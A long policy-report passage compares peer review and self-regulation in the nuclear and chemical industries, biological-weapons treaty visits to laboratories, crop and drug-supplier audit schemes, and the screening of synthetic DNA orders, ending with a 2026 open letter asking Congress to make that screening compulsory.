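INPO and Responsible Care each began after a disaster that damaged a whole industry's reputation, and in both, companies promised to do more than the law required. The most basic difference is that INPO sent people to inspect plants. For its first decade and more, Responsible Care in the United States was closer to a shared promise with self-assessment than to peer review, so the studies of it are good evidence against codes that nobody checks but weaker evidence against peer visits.

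The two schemes also operated under different conditions. American nuclear operators share liability by law, while no statute requires a chemical company to pay for a rival's explosion. INPO has 22 members, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room and know who is doing badly. The chemical association had well over a hundred, making everything from chlorine to cosmetics ingredients, and an expert on one process might have little useful to say about another. Chemical plants had regulators too, but unlike nuclear plants, they did not each have a resident government inspector instructed to read the peers' report. Chemical companies also had no equivalent of NEIL, which insures nearly the whole nuclear industry and sees every INPO evaluation. INPO could give a plant a numerical rating, present it to the company's board and suspend the member, whereas King and Lenox blamed Responsible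 Care's poor results on its lack of explicit sanctions.

Comparing two industries cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because the industries differ on all of them. Peach Bottom is a little more informative, because several conditions stayed the same there while the outcome changed. Philadelphia Electric shared liability with the other utilities, belonged to a small club and had an insurer that received its grades from late 1984. It still failed to correct the causes that INPO had described. The changes were that the NRC closed the plant in 1987 and that, in January 1988, INPO took its case to the directors, who could replace the people in charge.

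## Visits to biological laboratories under the weapons treaty, 1990s to 2026

American nuclear operators reviewed one another under a regulator with inspectors at every plant, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gives no international body the right to routinely inspect biological laboratories. Since 1987 its members have instead exchanged yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about their biodefence programmes, relevant laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and national laws. Only 54% of members sent one in 2023, according to Espona's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, published in 2024 by the United Nations disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The treaty's small support unit collects the declarations but has no mandate to assess them.

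### The talks that failed in 2001

In 1991 the treaty's members created VEREX, a group of experts, to study whether anyone could check compliance. VEREX identified 21 possible measures, from watching scientific publications to inspecting sites. After a special conference in 1994, a second group began to negotiate a binding protocol.

*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, describes the three main elements of the draft protocol as it stood in August 2000. Each year, states would declare the facilities that could serve either peaceful or military purposes. If there was evidence of a breach, an international team could carry out a challenge investigation. Teams would also visit declared facilities, without any accusation of a breach, to check whether the declarations were clear and accurate.

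The American drug industry accepted the declarations and the challenge investigations but opposed visits made without an accusation, because it thought they were not worth the risk to companies' trade secrets and reputations. The Federation of American Scientists considered these visits essential. Klotz and colleagues included members of the Federation and members of a committee of the drug companies' trade association.

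Companies' fear of losing secrets had a basis in biology. A company may spend years developing the strain of bacterium that makes its product, and a thief needs only a trace of it to grow more. The US Congress warned in a 1999 law that losing a strain during an arms control visit could cost billions of dollars. The fear about reputation is also understandable, since neighbours who hear that weapons inspectors have been at a vaccine plant may assume it is under suspicion, even if the visit was routine.

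Both sides agreed on managed access, rules that negotiators had already worked out for chemical weapons inspections. The visitors and the host negotiate what the visitors will see. The host may withhold a secret but must make every reasonable effort to answer the visitors' question in another way. For example, a company that won't reveal its recipe for growing a bacterium might show how much growth medium it buys. Klotz and colleagues wanted the managers of each American site, not the government, to make these decisions, because managers know which information is secret. Managers do know this, but they would also know what to hide from the visitors.

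In 2001 the United States recommended ending the talks on the protocol, and they collapsed. Opponents argued that the protocol's measures were not feasible and would do little to improve compliance.

### A plan for trial inspections

In 2004, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, brought together fourteen scientists and managers with experience in the American drug and biotechnology industries to design a test. They thought policymakers had given up without one. According to CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), the 1999 law also required the government to run trial inspections, but neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had run any.

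The group planned trials at companies that volunteered. Before each one, the inspectors would study public information about the site and choose their tactics. They would then spend about five days there, starting with a tour that included the collection of microbial strains and a sample of a finished product. Next, they would read records chosen to overlap, so that anyone who falsified one would have to falsify several. They would interview staff in meeting rooms and on the production line. Finally, they would cross-check the important facts and ask whether the site made scientific, operational and financial sense.

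Stiefel and colleagues describe how United Nations inspectors confronted Iraqi officials in 1995 with documents showing that Iraq had imported far more growth medium than civilian laboratories could use. The documents did not prove that Iraq had made weapons, but under pressure the officials admitted to a biological weapons programme.

The group wanted teams of industry experts, academics who had worked in industry and retired officials, so many of the inspectors would have been peers in the sense of this report. The organisers would screen the inspectors for conflicts of interest, and the inspectors would sign the host's confidentiality agreement. Companies could black out confidential data unrelated to the treaty. An observer from the host and an independent ombudsman would follow the whole trial and write separate evaluations.

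The group's best answer to the industry's objection was that drug companies already admit inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States. The group counted 16 similarities between an FDA inspection and its own plan, and found that the trial would be more burdensome only in the size of the delegation and possibly the length of the stay. However, a company might reasonably worry more about an international team under a future treaty, because its members could come from countries where the company's competitors are based.

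The group expected factories to be easier to judge than development laboratories, because a factory repeats the same process from batch to batch. It also had to decide where research ends and development begins, since the treaty does not ban research. Will Carpenter, who had represented the chemical industry in the negotiations on chemical weapons, rated the difficulty of monitoring at 1 for nuclear weapons, 10 to 100 for chemical weapons, and 100 to 1,000 for biological weapons. The plan shows what experienced people in the industry considered tolerable, but not whether their methods would have detected cheating.

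### France proposes peer review

At the treaty's 2011 review conference, France proposed that members voluntarily review one another. It modeled the proposal on the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, and argued that peer review had helped the task force's members carry out recommendations they had written themselves. Peer review under the treaty could cover national laws, biosecurity standards, codes of conduct for scientists and operational planning.

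France borrowed the idea of mutual review from the Financial Action Task Force, but not the task force's powers over its members. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each host would decide what to show and to whom. This discretion made the proposal acceptable to governments that would never have agreed to inspections, but it also caused most of the later criticism.

Espona counted six exercises between 2013 and 2022, in which 43 states took part. Stiefel and colleagues repeated both figures in August 2025.

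| Exercise | Scope | Reviewers | Access | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, December 2013 | Rules on dangerous pathogens, export controls, training | Experts from nine states | Presentations and two laboratories | Gaps and good practices; some participants preferred formal verification |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands (Benelux), June to November 2015 | Declarations about biodefence and national laws | Officials from the three states | Each other's declarations and five facilities | Adequate biosafety; different approaches to biosecurity |
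| Germany, August 2016 | One military laboratory | 20 participants from other states and an independent observer | Most of the building, documents and staff | Activities within the treaty's limits |
| Morocco, May 2017 | Biosafety, biosecurity and the handling of pathogens | 16 experts, from ten states and the treaty's support unit | Presentations and five institutions | Recommendations on law, a national programme and awareness |
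| Georgia, November 2018 | One public health laboratory | 19 experts from 17 states, and three observers | The building and its grounds; four experts entered the high-containment laboratory | Nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes |
| Kyrgyzstan, August 2022 | A draft biosafety law, national practice and needs for assistance | Experts from five states and several international bodies | Documents and presentations | Advice on the law and on how ministries should coordinate |

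The exercises shared a name but differed widely in content. In Kyrgyzstan the organisers had planned to visit a city laboratory, but according to UNIDIR the visit did not take place. That left a workshop on legislation, which was useful to a government drafting a biosafety law but showed nothing about how laboratory staff work.

The hosts also had different aims. Germany and Georgia wanted to show that a particular laboratory complied with the treaty, while Morocco and Kyrgyzstan mainly wanted advice. This probably affected how frank they were, because a host that wants advice has a reason to show the weak points that a host trying to prove its innocence has a reason to hide. The Moroccan presenters openly described what their system lacked. The visitors' recommendations included a list of dangerous materials and a body to link the ministries. A year later, Morocco's National Institute of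 Hygiene and the US State Department held a seminar in Rabat to turn the recommendations into an action plan.

### The Benelux countries check each other's declarations

Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands began by reviewing documents. Each country formed a team from its departments of defence, public health and foreign affairs. Most team members had helped write their own country's declaration, so they knew which questions were easy to answer vaguely.

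In the first phase, the teams assessed two parts of one another's 2015 declarations. One part described biodefence programmes and the laboratories that worked on them. The other listed the laws and regulations that put the treaty into effect, and the teams concentrated on the oversight of biosafety and biosecurity.

The teams then met to resolve unclear points and visited the laboratories to check whether each declaration matched what they found on site. On 9 November they visited a defence laboratory in Brussels. On 17 November they visited the national health laboratory and another health institute in Luxembourg, and on 27 November an applied research organisation and the national public health institute in the Netherlands.

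The three governments concluded that biosafety standards were adequate in all three countries. Their approaches to biosecurity differed, which the governments thought was partly justified because the right measures depend on what a laboratory does and what it can afford. The officials who compile the declarations received detailed comments on their work, which the treaty's support unit is not allowed to give them. Participants wanted more time and a meeting before the visits to agree on which issues needed attention.

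This was the best design of the six for finding errors, because the reviewers arrived with a written claim that they could check against the building and its staff. Each country was both host and reviewer, so none could demand openness that it refused to give. But the reviewers were officials of three close allies, no outsider took part, and the governments did not publish the written assessments, so observers in other countries cannot confirm that the checks were thorough.

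### Two days in a military laboratory in Munich

In August 2016 Germany opened the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, its main military laboratory for medical biodefence, to visitors. Lentzos attended as an independent observer, and the German authorities allowed her to publish her account of the visit, *Increasing Transparency in Biodefence* (2016).

A laboratory of this kind can easily attract suspicion. The institute develops ways to diagnose and treat the diseases that an attacker might spread, so it has to keep the organisms that cause them. Its freezers held 2,339 strains that require high containment, and its guide told visitors that the institute had more than 400 strains of anthrax.

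The organisers divided the 20 participants into ten visitors, who were biologists, and ten monitors, who were mostly diplomats or arms control officials. The visitors toured the building on the first afternoon while the monitors heard presentations about German policy. Two monitors preferred the tour and joined it, which made 12 visitors, and these split into two teams of six. (Espona divides the original ten into four biology experts and six observers.)

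In principle, the visitors had wide access. They could ask to enter rooms, interview staff, look briefly at laboratory notebooks and read documents with a low security classification. An escort would take photographs for them, but the institute kept the pictures. If the hosts refused a request for reasons of safety, security or privacy, they had to explain why and offer an alternative, much as managed access requires.

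Lentzos's team walked through the basement first. Two storage rooms were locked, so an escort fetched the keys, and the visitors found ordinary stores in both. One visitor asked why a sign described a room as a level 2 laboratory, suitable for moderately dangerous organisms, when it had no safety cabinet. The guide said nobody was doing research there and the institute used the label to keep its options open. Four other rooms were off limits because of asbestos. The hosts had covered the nameplates on the doors to protect personal data. Upstairs, the team saw only four or five people at work in around 20 laboratories, perhaps because it was the holiday season.

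After the tour, one team asked for documents rather than see more rooms. It asked how the institute assesses research that someone could misuse, and what the institute checks before sending a pathogen elsewhere. The other team went back to the laboratories, where the guide explained the equipment and opened some of the refrigerators. The next morning, two visitors put on protective suits and entered the high-containment laboratory with three staff members. The rest watched through a window and asked about accidents, power failures and who could get in at night.

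The biologists then met for an hour without their hosts. They agreed that the floor space, equipment and stocks matched Germany's declaration. Their leader would not write "full compliance", because they had not seen everything. Some wanted more modern access controls for the strain collection, while others doubted that these would make it safer. The group also noted that one senior scientist led research projects and was responsible for both safety and security. They considered this a possible conflict of interest, since he might have to stop his own experiment. One team had asked for the safety incident report but had not received it. The visitors attributed this to an oversight or a lack of time.

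The visitors presented their summary to everyone, including the hosts, and made a few small changes after comments. The summary described the access controls as suitable, though not state of the art. It also noted that incident reporting "could have been made available". Without that document, the visitors lacked what could have been their best evidence of how the institute learns from accidents. Lentzos's detailed description of the summary does not mention the possible conflict of interest, which was raised in the closed meeting and was a sharper criticism than any she reports from the summary.

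Lentzos thought the visit had met its aims and that the visitors had judged the institute compliant with a high degree of confidence. She also saw problems with the method. The organisers had based the rules on chemical weapons inspections, but the visitors held no formal interviews and asked for no photographs because these felt out of place on a visit by invitation. They had not met beforehand to divide up the work, so they acted largely as individuals. Lentzos recommended a preparatory meeting, more discussion of people and procedures, and more time for hosts and visitors to learn from each other.

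The visit gave good evidence that the institute resembled its declaration, but much weaker evidence that nobody there was running a small prohibited project, which might need only one of its ordinary laboratories. The visitors believed the hosts would have handed over the incident report if pressed, but as guests they found it hard to insist.

### The critics and the supporters

Several governments have argued that these exercises reassure people without good reason. Iran warned of a "false sense of assurance", and Cuba doubted that a completely voluntary exercise could assess how well a state applies the treaty. Espona also cites a diplomatic note in which Russia complained that one exercise created an illusion of legitimacy and transparency. Russia sent the note on 10 October 2018, five weeks before the visit to Georgia, so it cannot have been responding to what the experts saw there.

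One government told researchers from Johns Hopkins University that the assurance these visits provide is largely illusory, because hosts control access to the facilities, staff, activities and information. In Munich the visitors had a good deal of choice inside the building, but Germany had chosen which of the five biodefence facilities it declared that year to open. Letting the host choose the facility raises the risk that a visit will miss a problem.

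The exercises are also hard to compare. The reviewers in Georgia and Morocco asked different questions and had no common scale, so a reader cannot tell which laboratory was better run. A country that repeated its exercise after five years would have the same difficulty measuring its own progress.

None of the exercises included a way to measure lasting effects. Espona describes each one as a snapshot and found it unclear whether the hosts later filled the gaps that visitors had identified. France gave participants a questionnaire at the end, but it could only record their opinions of the event. Morocco's follow-up seminar is the clearest sign that a host meant to act, but the evidence shows only a plan, not whether laboratories became safer.

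Some states also worry that voluntary visits will distract from a binding system of verification. China has said that the visits should contribute to such a system and not hinder it. This worry is less convincing because no binding system was close when the visits started. The talks had collapsed ten years before France made its proposal.

Supporters reply that they never offered peer review as a substitute for verification. They value the exercises for practical benefits, some of which are plausible. An exercise makes ministries that rarely talk to each other explain their system to outsiders, and in Kyrgyzstan this led officials to map who was responsible for what. Experts meet colleagues abroad whom they can call later. A host that discovers a gap can ask other members for help. Georgia and Germany also concluded from the 2018 visit that a laboratory can be very open without revealing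 its legitimate secrets. This bears directly on the drug industry's old objection, though that laboratory had no commercial rivals.

Both sides can be right, because they disagree mostly about what the exercises are for. The exercises look like a worthwhile, if unproven, way to improve laws and share good practice, but they are weak evidence that a country under suspicion has no weapons programme.

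The treaty's members as a whole have not adopted the practice. In 2016, 13 states asked the review conference to encourage more voluntary exercises, but the final document left out their wording. In 2022, France and its partners proposed regular meetings to compare experiences and collect them in a compendium. That year's review conference did create a working group on strengthening the treaty, which could discuss verification, compliance and transparency.

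### Standard methods and samples

Stiefel and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, saw the working group as the best opportunity in more than two decades. Their August 2025 proposals would make peer review more uniform and harder to stage. States would agree in advance on the focus, the procedure and the information that visitors should collect. Visitors would also take samples, starting on a small scale.

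Laboratory work leaves many traces. Visitors could swab centrifuges, freezers and door handles, or test used gloves, dust and waste water. They could also test employees' blood for antibodies from an earlier infection. They would then compare the results with the research the laboratory says it does. A host can easily tidy a room before a visit, but it is much harder to remove every residue from the cracks and ventilation grates.

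NTI's team wants non-governmental organisations to pilot this first with companies or universities. The aim would be to find the minimum information needed for a clear picture of a laboratory's work, and incentives that would persuade hosts to take part. The team also recommends a separate joint assessment of how well each state carries out the treaty. Each country would assess itself and outside experts would then examine it, as in the World Health Organization's reviews of countries' readiness for health emergencies.

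Common procedures would address the complaint that the exercises are not comparable. Sampling would reduce the host's control over what visitors learn, although the host would still choose the laboratory. But companies would again worry about losing a valuable strain, and blood tests intrude on employees' privacy. The CSIS group had been more cautious, proposing that inspectors in its first trial automatically sample only a finished product. It wanted to use the trials to test any further sampling methods until both industry and the inspectors were satisfied.

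Lentzos found that formal inspection tools did not suit a visit by invitation, but NTI's team would add more of them. The better choice depends on what reviewers want to find out. A swab may detect an organism that the laboratory never declared, but it cannot show whether a technician is afraid to report a spill, so Lentzos's preparatory meeting and longer conversations would probably help more in a review of safety procedures. Each added test also gives a potential host another reason not to invite reviewers.

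### What carries over to companies

In all six exercises, states reviewed each other, mostly at public or military laboratories. They mainly checked whether a country kept to a treaty and had suitable laws, so the exercises are only indirect evidence of how well companies could review each other. The visitors to Morocco did see an animal vaccine plant belonging to a company, Biopharma, but Espona describes all five sites there as government institutions and laboratories, and one stop on a national tour is much less than a full review of a company.

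Some of the methods would still work. Two biotechnology companies could exchange written descriptions of their procedures and then check them on site, as the Benelux countries did. They could use managed access to protect secrets, and give the reviewers an hour alone to form a view before the host comments. An independent observer like Lentzos would help outsiders judge whether the review was serious. The reviewers should also decide beforehand which documents they must see, and list in their report any the host did not provide.

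The incentives are harder to transfer to companies. A government can order a military institute to admit visitors, and the institute has no customers to lose. A company has to protect its products from the people best qualified to review it. Governments also paid for much of this work. The European Union supported the exercises in Morocco and Kyrgyzstan, and Germany supported the one in Georgia. Companies would have to pay for reviews themselves or persuade someone else that the results were worth funding.

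Reviews between individual laboratories, which King's College London recommends for high-risk sites, would avoid some of the diplomacy. Latin American governments and Spain have organised visits on a larger scale than any of the six exercises. In 2015 the visits covered 20 laboratories in Ecuador and concentrated on biosafety and biosecurity. Espona counts these as voluntary visits rather than peer review exercises. As one of the follow-up steps, Chile developed a national biosecurity plan.

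A review between laboratories could also be backed by a regulator, which the treaty lacks. In Germany, for example, a laboratory that works with pathogens needs a licence from the public health or veterinary authority. If such an authority asked to see the peers' recommendations and the laboratory's response, the director would find it much harder to ignore the recommendations. But staff might then tell the visitors less. American nuclear operators tried to solve this problem by letting the regulator's inspectors read the review reports but not take copies.

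## Biotechnology companies' own schemes, 2008 to 2026

Biotechnology and drug companies seldom invite competitors to examine how they work. When they do check one another, they usually write the rules together and pay outside auditors to apply them, or each company examines its own suppliers. Makers of synthetic DNA have done less. The largest agreed on common rules for screening orders in 2009, but the rules did not include regular visits or audits.

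### Crop companies write the rules and hire the auditors

A company that develops a genetically modified crop has to keep the new seed apart from other seed for years, in greenhouses, trial fields and warehouses. An importing country may refuse a shipment of grain if it finds a trait it has not approved, and growers who never planted the crop can lose sales too. In the late 2000s the six largest providers of genetically modified seed joined a programme called Excellence Through Stewardship (ETS). Business Record's *Biotech seed companies to self-regulate genetic material* reported that their trade association, the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), would design and run it.

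BIO said the programme would promote trust in the food supply and help trade run smoothly. It wrote a set of principles, published a guide to applying them, and set up an audit programme to verify that companies had done so. Members such as Corteva agree to follow the principles, help write the guides and have independent auditors examine their plant biotechnology work. According to Monsanto's *Excellence Through Stewardship*, the audits ran on a three-year schedule that included the company's global headquarters and US operations.

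ETS is therefore a third-party audit against criteria that the industry wrote. The companies' experts help shape the audit questions but don't inspect each other's facilities. Outsiders mostly see the certificate. The International Rice Research Institute, a non-profit plant breeder in the Philippines, announced its third ETS certification in May 2026, after nearly a decade in the programme (IRRI (2026)). Since certificates need renewing, a member that fails an audit presumably risks losing its certificate. How much that matters depends on whether its customers and research partners ask to see one.

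The programme has spread well beyond its founders. CropLife's *Excellence Through Stewardship Reaches 30 Members* lists Chinese seed companies and public research centres alongside BASF and Bayer. The Global Stewardship Group now runs the programme, according to WCIC, a crop research centre at the University of Wisconsin. When the group added a programme for gene-edited crops, it again chose to send third-party auditors to company sites, Agri-Pulse reported. Six companies, including Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta, were the first to join.

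### Drug companies share audits of their suppliers

Drug manufacturers have a more direct reason to audit other companies, because they are responsible for making sure their suppliers are fit for the job and the FDA does not audit every firm in the supply chain. If each manufacturer sent its own auditors, a popular supplier might receive dozens of nearly identical visits, according to Rx-360's *Strengthening Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Oversight Through Third-Party Auditing* (2026). Rx-360 is a non-profit consortium of drug companies and suppliers, founded in 2009 partly to share the auditing.

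A manufacturer that wants a supplier audited asks Rx-360 to arrange it. Rx-360 looks for other customers of the same supplier and splits the cost among all the customers without telling them who the others are. A third-party auditor visits the site with a checklist that Rx-360's members developed. The auditor marks each problem as "potentially critical" or "other", and the customers decide for themselves how serious it is. Rx-360 also tracks the supplier's corrections until they are complete, and the customers cannot drop this step to save money.

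Another drug company can later license the report for $5,000, or $2,500 if it is a member, but only if the supplier agrees to release it to that company. A supplier can therefore withhold an embarrassing report from a new customer, although the refusal may make the customer suspicious. Suppliers do not pass or fail, and Rx-360 issues no certificate. The reports never expire, so a buyer has to check how long ago the visit took place.

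The Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Initiative (PSCI), an association of drug and healthcare companies, runs a scheme similar to Rx-360's. Its auditors examine management, ethics, human rights, health and safety, and the environment, whereas Rx-360 concentrates on the quality and integrity of materials. Under PSCI's (2025) rules for auditors, a member can hire an approved firm or send its own staff. A visit by a drug company's own safety auditors is the closest either scheme comes to peer review, though the auditors still represent a customer.

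PSCI's rules include several of the precautions that make a visit hard to stage. The supplier completes a questionnaire, which the auditors check at least two weeks before the visit. On site, the auditors should be free to go wherever they think necessary instead of following a route chosen by managers. They pick workers at random, for example from the attendance list, and interview them without managers in the room. At a site with more than a thousand workers, they would normally interview 20 to 40. If a worker reveals something that the auditors cannot confirm from documents, the auditors keep it from the site's managers and may pass it confidentially to PSCI or the member company.

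The audits are weak in scope and time. An audit can leave out part of a site if the report explains the omission, and PSCI suggests only two to four auditor-days for health, safety and the environment, even at a large chemical plant. Auditors can also do the whole visit by video, sometimes with recordings made by the supplier, which give the supplier a great deal of control over what the auditors see.

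PSCI is stricter about follow-up. Auditors grade each finding as critical, major or minor, and record a problem even if the supplier fixes it during the visit. A supplier that clears a blocked gangway, for example, still has to explain why it was blocked. The supplier should return an updated plan within 30 working days and report progress, typically every three months, until it has closed every finding. If documents can't prove that a correction worked, an auditor returns to check. PSCI also gives no pass or fail result, and the supplier decides whether members other than the one that ordered the audit may see the report.

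Customers provide most of the pressure to act on findings in both schemes. A supplier that ignores a critical finding may lose the contract, and the manufacturer has its own reason to act because it remains responsible for its medicines. American law also adds pressure by allowing drug companies to trade only with authorised partners, and Rx-360 (2026) has added checks of suppliers' licences to its audits to reflect this requirement.

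However, Rx-360 warns that commercial pressure can give suppliers a reason to hide problems, because a customer who audits them may use the findings to bargain over the price. Rx-360 sells an alternative to these audits, so it has an interest in saying this, but the danger is real and would be worse if the auditor were a competitor. PSCI already tells members who attend an audit to keep to matters that concern their own company, to avoid breaking competition law. Rival biotechnology companies that reviewed each other would need a rule at least as strict.

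These schemes show that life sciences companies will let outsiders visit their sites and question their staff when a buyer insists. It is harder to tell how much safer suppliers have become, because only the suppliers and their customers see the reports. Neither scheme deals mainly with the most important question for a DNA synthesis company, which is whether it should have sent a product to the person who ordered it.

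### A common protocol for DNA orders

In 2006 a reporter from the *Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a flat in London. The segment was harmless on its own, but the story drew attention to an industry that would post pieces of a pathogen to a private address. In 2009 Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The five companies claimed to have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009).

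Members commit to a Harmonized Screening Protocol, which the consortium updated in 2017. They compare each ordered gene sequence with a shared database of regulated pathogens and with public reference collections. They also check who the customer is, keep records, refuse some orders and report suspicious ones. Software does the initial comparison, but a person usually has to review a match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The reviewer checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence and permission to handle it.

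An applicant to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) must demonstrate that it can screen orders, but the IGSC does not require any retest after that, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). That paper comes from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit that brings together researchers and companies. The IGSC had 23 members by 2022. New members have included the Chinese company BGI and a laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, the first academic member, BioSpace reported in *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives*.

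The entry test makes IGSC a little stricter than the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was in its first years, when companies assessed themselves. But a company that passed in 2012 could since have replaced its software, lost the biologist who reviewed the difficult orders and doubled its sales without triggering another test.

The market share is also uncertain. The consortium still put its members' share at about 80% in 2022, when it had more than four times as many members as at the start. Both figures could be right, since the market grew and new firms entered it. But the 80% is the consortium's own estimate, and it measures capacity, not orders. EBRC considers the proportion of DNA that companies screen to be unknown. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened, but this may just be the consortium's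 80% subtracted from 100%. Even if the 80% is accurate, it shows only how much of the market has promised to screen.

American policy has also relied on companies' own word. The White House published a screening framework in 2024, and providers could state publicly that they followed it. Twist Bioscience (2024), one of the biggest producers, declared in a statement signed by its chief executive that it screened orders, checked customers who wanted sequences of concern, reported suspect orders and kept records. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen, so a provider has a commercial reason to make such a declaration, but less reason to spend money on following it if nobody checks.

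An outsider can learn different things from the different kinds of evidence about a provider:

| Evidence | What an outsider learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the consortium | The company could screen when it joined | Whether it still does, and how carefully |
| A signed declaration | Someone senior stands behind the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| A good score on a set of test sequences | The software recognises the dangerous sequences in the set | Whether staff act on its warnings |
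| A refused test order | The software and the staff stopped that order | How they treat other orders |
| An audit of records | How staff handled a sample of real customers | What happened to orders outside the sample |

### What happens when someone places a test order

The newspaper's 2006 order tested one company before the common protocol existed, so it is evidence of why the industry needed rules, but not of whether they work. Unlike a declaration, though, a test order can reveal what staff do when they don't know anyone is watching.

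A single result is hard to interpret, however, because a provider may trust a known researcher more readily than a stranger, and a shipment does not show whether the software missed the sequence or the staff failed to check the customer. A tester would have to order from many providers to judge the industry.

Test orders can damage trust, because a company that fails a secret test may feel ambushed. Publishing the details would also help the people whom screening is meant to stop. A scheme in which providers agreed in advance to receive unannounced orders, and got the results privately, would avoid some of these problems. It would also give consortium members the retest they have lacked.

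Industry has put more effort into testing software. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues, 2024) describes how a working group of the consortium began to build a common set of test sequences. Four developers of screening tools ran sequences from three groups of controlled organisms through their systems to establish a baseline for measuring accuracy and comparing tools. Experts do not fully agree on which sequences are dangerous, so two tools can give different results without either being faulty.

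EBRC's *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening* outlines a related project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory. The project's test data would support conformity assessment, a formal judgment of whether a provider's screening meets a standard. This would be a real improvement on a signature, but it would still mostly examine the screening tool. For AI companies, the equivalent would be closer to a model evaluation than to a review of institutional procedures.

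### IBBIS and a standard for checking customers

The cost of building screening software used to give small providers a reasonable excuse for not screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss foundation launched in 2024, has largely removed that excuse by giving away a screening tool called the Common Mechanism, or commec. Companies in the United States, the European Union and China use it. IBBIS also brings companies and experts together to work on international standards, and advises providers on checking customers.

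IBBIS works mostly by persuasion, and wants more than 80% of companies to screen to a high standard by 2030. In a 2026 funding application, it wrote that fewer than ten people in the world worked full-time on contacting synthesis companies and encouraging them to adopt screening tools. A company typically takes seven months from first contact to adoption. In an update that autumn, IBBIS reported that the number of organisations using its tool had grown by 25% in three months, from a low base. Organisations in 16 countries were at some stage between first interest and regular use, and a large Chinese provider had gone from considering the tool to completing its tests in six weeks. These figures come from IBBIS's own documents, which were meant to attract donors, and they don't measure how well companies use the tool.

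Screening sequences is easier to standardise than screening customers. A computer can compare two sequences, but a person has to decide whether "Dr Smith, Department of Biology" exists, works where she says and has a good reason for her order. EBRC notes that many people in a laboratory often share one account, and that providers who sell through distributors may never deal with the final user. Hovde and colleagues interviewed providers and scientists who buy DNA, and nearly all of them said the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about what counts as good enough. A careful provider can't tell whether it is doing too much, and customers don't know which documents the next provider will accept.

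Experts at a 2025 meeting in Amsterdam asked for minimum standards for customer screening and suggested that third parties could publicly recognise companies that follow good practice (NTI, 2025). By July 2026 Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, was paying EBRC and IBBIS to build an "auditable" standard for these checks (*GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*, 2026).

The word "auditable" matters because an instruction to make sure that customers are legitimate gives an auditor nothing to check except the company's assurance that it did so. If the provider instead had to record, before shipping an order, who confirmed the customer's employer, how and on what date, an auditor could draw fifty orders from the shipping log and look for the matching records. These records would also make peer review more useful, because a visiting reviewer from another provider could spend less time establishing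 whether the checks took place and more time judging whether the decisions were sensible.

The project does not settle who would do the auditing. Order records reveal what customers are working on, so a drug company might object if its DNA supplier showed them to another provider. An independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement seems more realistic for reviewing the records themselves. If the standard is voluntary, careful companies could follow it while careless ones only claim to, as happens with the protocol now.

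### The letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, AI executives, scientists, former officials and gene synthesis companies published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (Quartz, 2026). Two American think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. NSCEB (2026), a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories.

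The signatories want providers of synthetic DNA to verify customers' identities, screen orders and keep records that investigators could use later, and they want similar duties for manufacturers of the machines that make DNA (HLTH's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic Call for Synthetic DNA Screening Regulations* (2026)). Scientists have known for more than twenty years how to rebuild some viruses from synthetic DNA, but everyone has relied on the fact that few people had the skill. The signatories' main reason for seeking these rules is that AI may remove that protection. They see "a real possibility" that this barrier will "meaningfully erode" (quoted in The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*). The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory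 procedures.

EBRC points out that an attacker with a good answer about a procedure would still have to grow the agent in quantity, prepare it and spread it effectively. But the argument for a mandate doesn't depend on AI having solved all of those problems. If a lack of skill no longer holds people back, a voluntary system has to rely more on every provider being careful, because a determined customer needs to find only one careless provider.

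Synthesis companies have commercial reasons to want the same law. A provider that questions an order uses an expert's time and may lose the sale to a competitor that asks no questions. Hovde and colleagues argue that a universal rule stops safety from being a competitive disadvantage. Industry representatives also fear that even a near miss would ruin public confidence in all of the companies, much as American utilities feared after Three Mile Island. AI companies give up less by supporting regulation, since most of the new duties would fall on others, though that is no reason to think they are wrong.

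One argument for keeping screening voluntary is that companies can update their methods faster than governments can. The consortium updated its protocol in 2017, while the American government's 2010 guidance was still unchanged in 2022, when EBRC complained that technology had overtaken it. A law that is slow to change could hold every company to an outdated method. EBRC also warned that heavy restrictions in one country would delay that country's research and weaken its companies without containing the risk abroad. IBBIS sees a benefit in voluntary screening where no law exists, because someone with bad intentions then cannot assume that any particular provider will let an order through. But it treats voluntary screening as preparation for mandates, not as a substitute.

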